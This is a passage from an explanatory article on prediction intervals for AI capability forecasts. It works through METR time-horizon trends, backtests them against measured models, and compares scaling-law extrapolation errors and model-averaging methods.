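$$\text{slope: } \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{S}} \qquad \text{line: } \hat{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t_0-\bar{t})^2}{S}} \qquad \text{new model: } \hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t_0-\bar{t})^2}{S}}$$

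The 1 accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, which more data can't reduce. The 1/n accounts for error in the line's average height. The last fraction accounts for error in the slope, which matters more the further *t₀* lies from the middle of the data.

The six METR models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 can be used to forecast one year past the last release, to 24 November 2026. That date is 661 days after the average release date, *S* is 616,790 and σ̂ is 0.34 doublings. The standard error for a new model is therefore 0.34 × √(1 + 0.17 + 0.71), or 0.47 doublings. With six points, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, or a factor of about 2.5 in each direction.

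| 95% interval for | All six models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time | 129 to 187 days | 76 to 257 days |
| The line on 24 November 2026 | 14 to 47 hours | 9 to 270 hours |
| A new model released that day | 10 to 62 hours | 8 to 310 hours |
| Central forecast | 25 hours | 50 hours |

When the trend is fitted to all six models, just over half of the prediction variance for a new model comes from that model's own scatter around the trend. If GPT-4 is excluded, uncertainty in the slope accounts for 83% of the variance, because the other five models were released within nine months of each other.

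All these ranges assume that growth is exponential and that models scatter independently around the line. If the horizons instead followed a random walk with drift, the central forecast would be 28 hours, with a range of 1.3 to 630 hours. That range is probably too wide, for the same reasons that the random-walk interval for the slope is.

The amount of progress in ability needed to double the time horizon may also change beyond the data. Almost half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. As an illustration, if each of those doublings needed a quarter as much progress in ability as a later one, and ability grew steadily, extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 would give a horizon of about 16 hours for November 2026, compared with 28 hours for a straight line through the first and last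 models. The five recent models are evidence against so large a correction, since all of them were already past 30 minutes and their horizons still doubled about every 118 days.

### METR's 2025 trend, one year on

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon (167 working hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though the paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031. They tested how far the date moved when they resampled tasks, attempts and models, changed the weighting, and added noise to the human times. They warned that the resulting ranges exclude future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, the two sources of most of their uncertainty.

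Enough time has passed to test the trend over one year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. The table extrapolates from that horizon using the published doubling time of 207 days, and the brackets show the results for the two ends of its 95% interval, 240 and 166 days.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
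|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 (70 to 74) | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 (77 to 86) | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 (96 to 119) | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 (132 to 188) | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 (163 to 254) | 719 |

The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, is 3.2 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 4.2, but METR measured almost 12 hours.

The figures aren't strictly comparable. The 207-day doubling time comes from METR's original tasks, and the horizons come from its enlarged set. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon also includes the correction of March 2026, while the other measurements predate it. But these changes can't explain the whole gap between the forecast and the measurements. On the original tasks, where METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 56 minutes, the horizons of the next four models in the table also exceed the forecast, even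 if it assumes a doubling time of 166 days. If the enlarged set raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the horizon on the original tasks would have been about 7.7 hours.

One unusual model can't explain the gap either, since all five models were above the range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 does seem to exaggerate the gap, though. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's own interval for that model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact. Barry's analysis for METR also gives lower estimates. When he left out the public tasks and corrected for noise in the human times, four versions of the success curve put the horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, which is still above 4.2 hours.

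The forecast depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same 207-day doubling time gives 5.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in the middle of Barry's lowest estimates. So the old pace might have held after o3, and much of the miss had already happened when o3 came out. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 lay above their long-run trend (p = 0.006) and said that progress might have been faster since 2024. The doubling time among their 2024 models was 143 days, which also gives 5.4 hours when starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

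The most likely explanation is that the process had changed before the forecast began, which fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found in other measures. The interval of 166 to 240 days couldn't have shown this change because it describes the average pace since 2019. It can be valid for that average and still be far too narrow for a forecast.

A prediction interval would have included the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6, which the confidence interval excludes. The line through the six models, the last of them released in November 2025, gives 6.7 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's release date. The 95% confidence interval for the line is 4.4 to 10 hours, and the prediction interval for a new model is 3.1 to 14.5 hours.

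The month-long (167-hour) horizon may also arrive early. Even if the horizon started at 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and doubled only every 207 days from then on, it would reach 167 hours in about April 2028, shortly before the published 80% interval begins.

### Measurements after Claude Opus 4.6

METR later measured GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But the 25-hour central forecast for November 2026 and most of the range around it are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements with these tasks.

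METR addressed this in a November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

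A horizon measured on the new tasks can't show by itself whether the old forecast was right, because changing the tasks can change the estimate, as the January change did for GPT-5. A prediction interval also covers only new models attempting the same kind of task, so it doesn't extend to the tasks that need judgment, even when the forecast date is near.

### Scaling laws on larger runs

Prediction intervals from an exponential trend keep widening, but those from a scaling law approach a maximum width because the formula levels off. In the earlier example with models of 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters and noise of 0.01, the 95% interval for the law's value extends about 0.04 either side at 100 billion parameters and 0.06 at 1 trillion. It never extends more than about 0.09 either side, however large the model, because the predicted loss approaches *E* and the uncertainty can't grow beyond the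 uncertainty in *E*. These narrow intervals are reliable only if the formula holds at larger sizes. The parabola fitted earlier to five losses, for example, was wrong by 0.14 at 100 billion parameters.

The direct check is to predict the results of larger runs that the fit did not include. In 2022 Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by the error in these predictions (the extrapolation error) rather than by how closely the laws fit the runs used to estimate them. Experiments by Kricheli and colleagues with small language models show that the two measures can give opposite rankings. They tested their two designs, the 12 fixed ratios and the grid, on the same larger runs. The table shows averages over several laws and five collections of text.

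| Design | R-squared, fitted runs | R-squared, held-out runs | Typical error, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratios | 0.985 | 0.837 | 0.237 |
| Grid | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.156 |

Part of the reversal is unsurprising, because each design's first column is computed on its own runs, and a narrow band of ratios is easier to fit. The held-out columns use the same runs for both designs, so they are a fair comparison. The 95% intervals for the held-out errors, 0.233 to 0.241 and 0.154 to 0.158, reflect only different random starts of the fitting program. They leave out variation between training seeds, because each combination of size and data was trained only once.

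The advantage of the grid may not hold in other studies. Kricheli and colleagues also drew subsets of equal size from ten public collections of training runs. At their recommended threshold, the more varied subsets predicted better in only 50% of comparisons. In their own experiments, the held-out models were not much larger than the fitted ones.

### Predicting accuracy instead of loss

Many developers care more about a model's accuracy on particular tasks than about its loss, but extrapolations of task accuracy can be less reliable. Kricheli and colleagues cite DataDecide, a 2025 study in which eight scaling law variants, all fitted at 100 tokens per parameter, failed to beat a naive baseline that used a single model size.

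*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* tests four laws for the accuracy of image models. The fits use training budgets of up to 50 million image presentations, and the tests go up to 400 million. One law depends only on the training budget. Another, the density law, adds a term for how many different images a model sees and how often they repeat. These are their average errors, in percentage points of accuracy, for four of the seven image collections:

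| Images | Budget-only law, fitted runs | Budget-only law, larger budgets | Density law, fitted runs | Density law, larger budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| nuPlan (driving) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 2.00 |
| ImageNet | 2.34 | 5.07 | 0.80 | 9.48 |
| YFCC15M (web photos) | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.19 | 2.24 |

The density law fits better in all four rows, but its predictions at larger budgets are better only for Maxar. For ImageNet, it has the lowest error of the four laws inside the fitted range and the highest outside it.

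At larger budgets, the 95% intervals for average error on ImageNet are 3.8 to 6.3 points for the budget-only law and 6.2 to 12.9 points for the density law. These intervals omit uncertainty from fitting and from training seeds, so they describe only how these particular fits would do on average over similar sets of runs. A developer who wants a range for one future model's accuracy needs a prediction interval, which would be wider.

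### Allowing for doubt about the curve

**Several curves side by side.** The simplest approach is to publish the forecast from every plausible curve. For the 11 METR horizons on the original tasks, a straight line, a line with a break in May 2024 and a parabola all fit the logarithms about equally well. These are their forecasts for 19 November 2026, a year after the last of the 11 models:

| Curve | Forecast | 95% prediction interval | Weight |
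|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12 hours | 5 to 31 hours | 21% |
| Line with a break | 24 hours | 12 to 47 hours | 33% |
| Parabola | 51 hours | 12 to 220 hours | 46% |

The interval for the line with a break is too narrow because it treats the break date as known. Readers can see that the choice of curve changes the forecast by a factor of four, but not how much to trust each curve. The list is also limited to shapes that somebody thought of, and none of these three has a ceiling.

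**Model averaging.** The weights in the last column combine the forecasts into one. If Δᵢ is the amount by which a curve's AICc exceeds the best one, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

The differences here are 0 for the parabola, 0.7 for the line with a break and 1.6 for the straight line. The weighted average of the logarithms gives a forecast of just under 30 hours. Its variance has to include the disagreement between curves as well as the uncertainty within each:

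$$V = \sum_i w_i\left[v_i + (f_i-\bar{f})^2\right]$$

where *fᵢ* is a curve's forecast in doublings, *vᵢ* is its prediction variance and *f̄* is the weighted average. The resulting 95% range is roughly 7 to 130 hours, and over half of the variance comes from disagreement between the curves.

Weights learned inside the fitted range may be wrong outside it, and on ImageNet they could be badly wrong. Suppose the four laws had been fitted to 20 runs by least squares, with root-mean-square errors in the same proportions as the published average errors. The density law, which made the worst forecast of the four, would then get more than 99% of the AIC weight, and the average would nearly match its forecast. Averaging protects against this only when the data leave the weight spread across several models, as they do for the METR horizons. An analyst who distrusts the weights can set them by hand,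 such as by making them equal, but the resulting range then partly reflects that choice.

**Rolling backtests.** An analyst can also pretend to stand at earlier dates, fit the curve to what existed then, and compare its forecasts with what came later. Here is a straight line on the log scale, fitted to the earliest of the same 11 horizons:

| Data up to | Forecast for | Forecast (95% interval, minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
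|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 30 (2.5 to 360) | 109 |
| October 2024 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 63 (10 to 390) | 173 |
| December 2024 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 85 (20 to 350) | 173 |

All three intervals contain the measured horizon, mostly because they are so wide. The central forecasts were too low by factors of 3.6, 2.7 and 2.0, which suggests the trend was speeding up. An analyst could respond by widening future intervals or by preferring a curve that bends upwards.

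The three forecasts are far from independent because they share most of their data and all cover the same year of fast growth. The horizon data span less than three years, which is barely enough for two separate one-year tests and too short to test a three-year forecast. Past forecast errors are a guide to future ones only if the process keeps changing about as often and as sharply as before. A laboratory fitting a scaling law can run the same kind of test by training size, holding out several sizes, but its largest planned run will still be larger than any of them.
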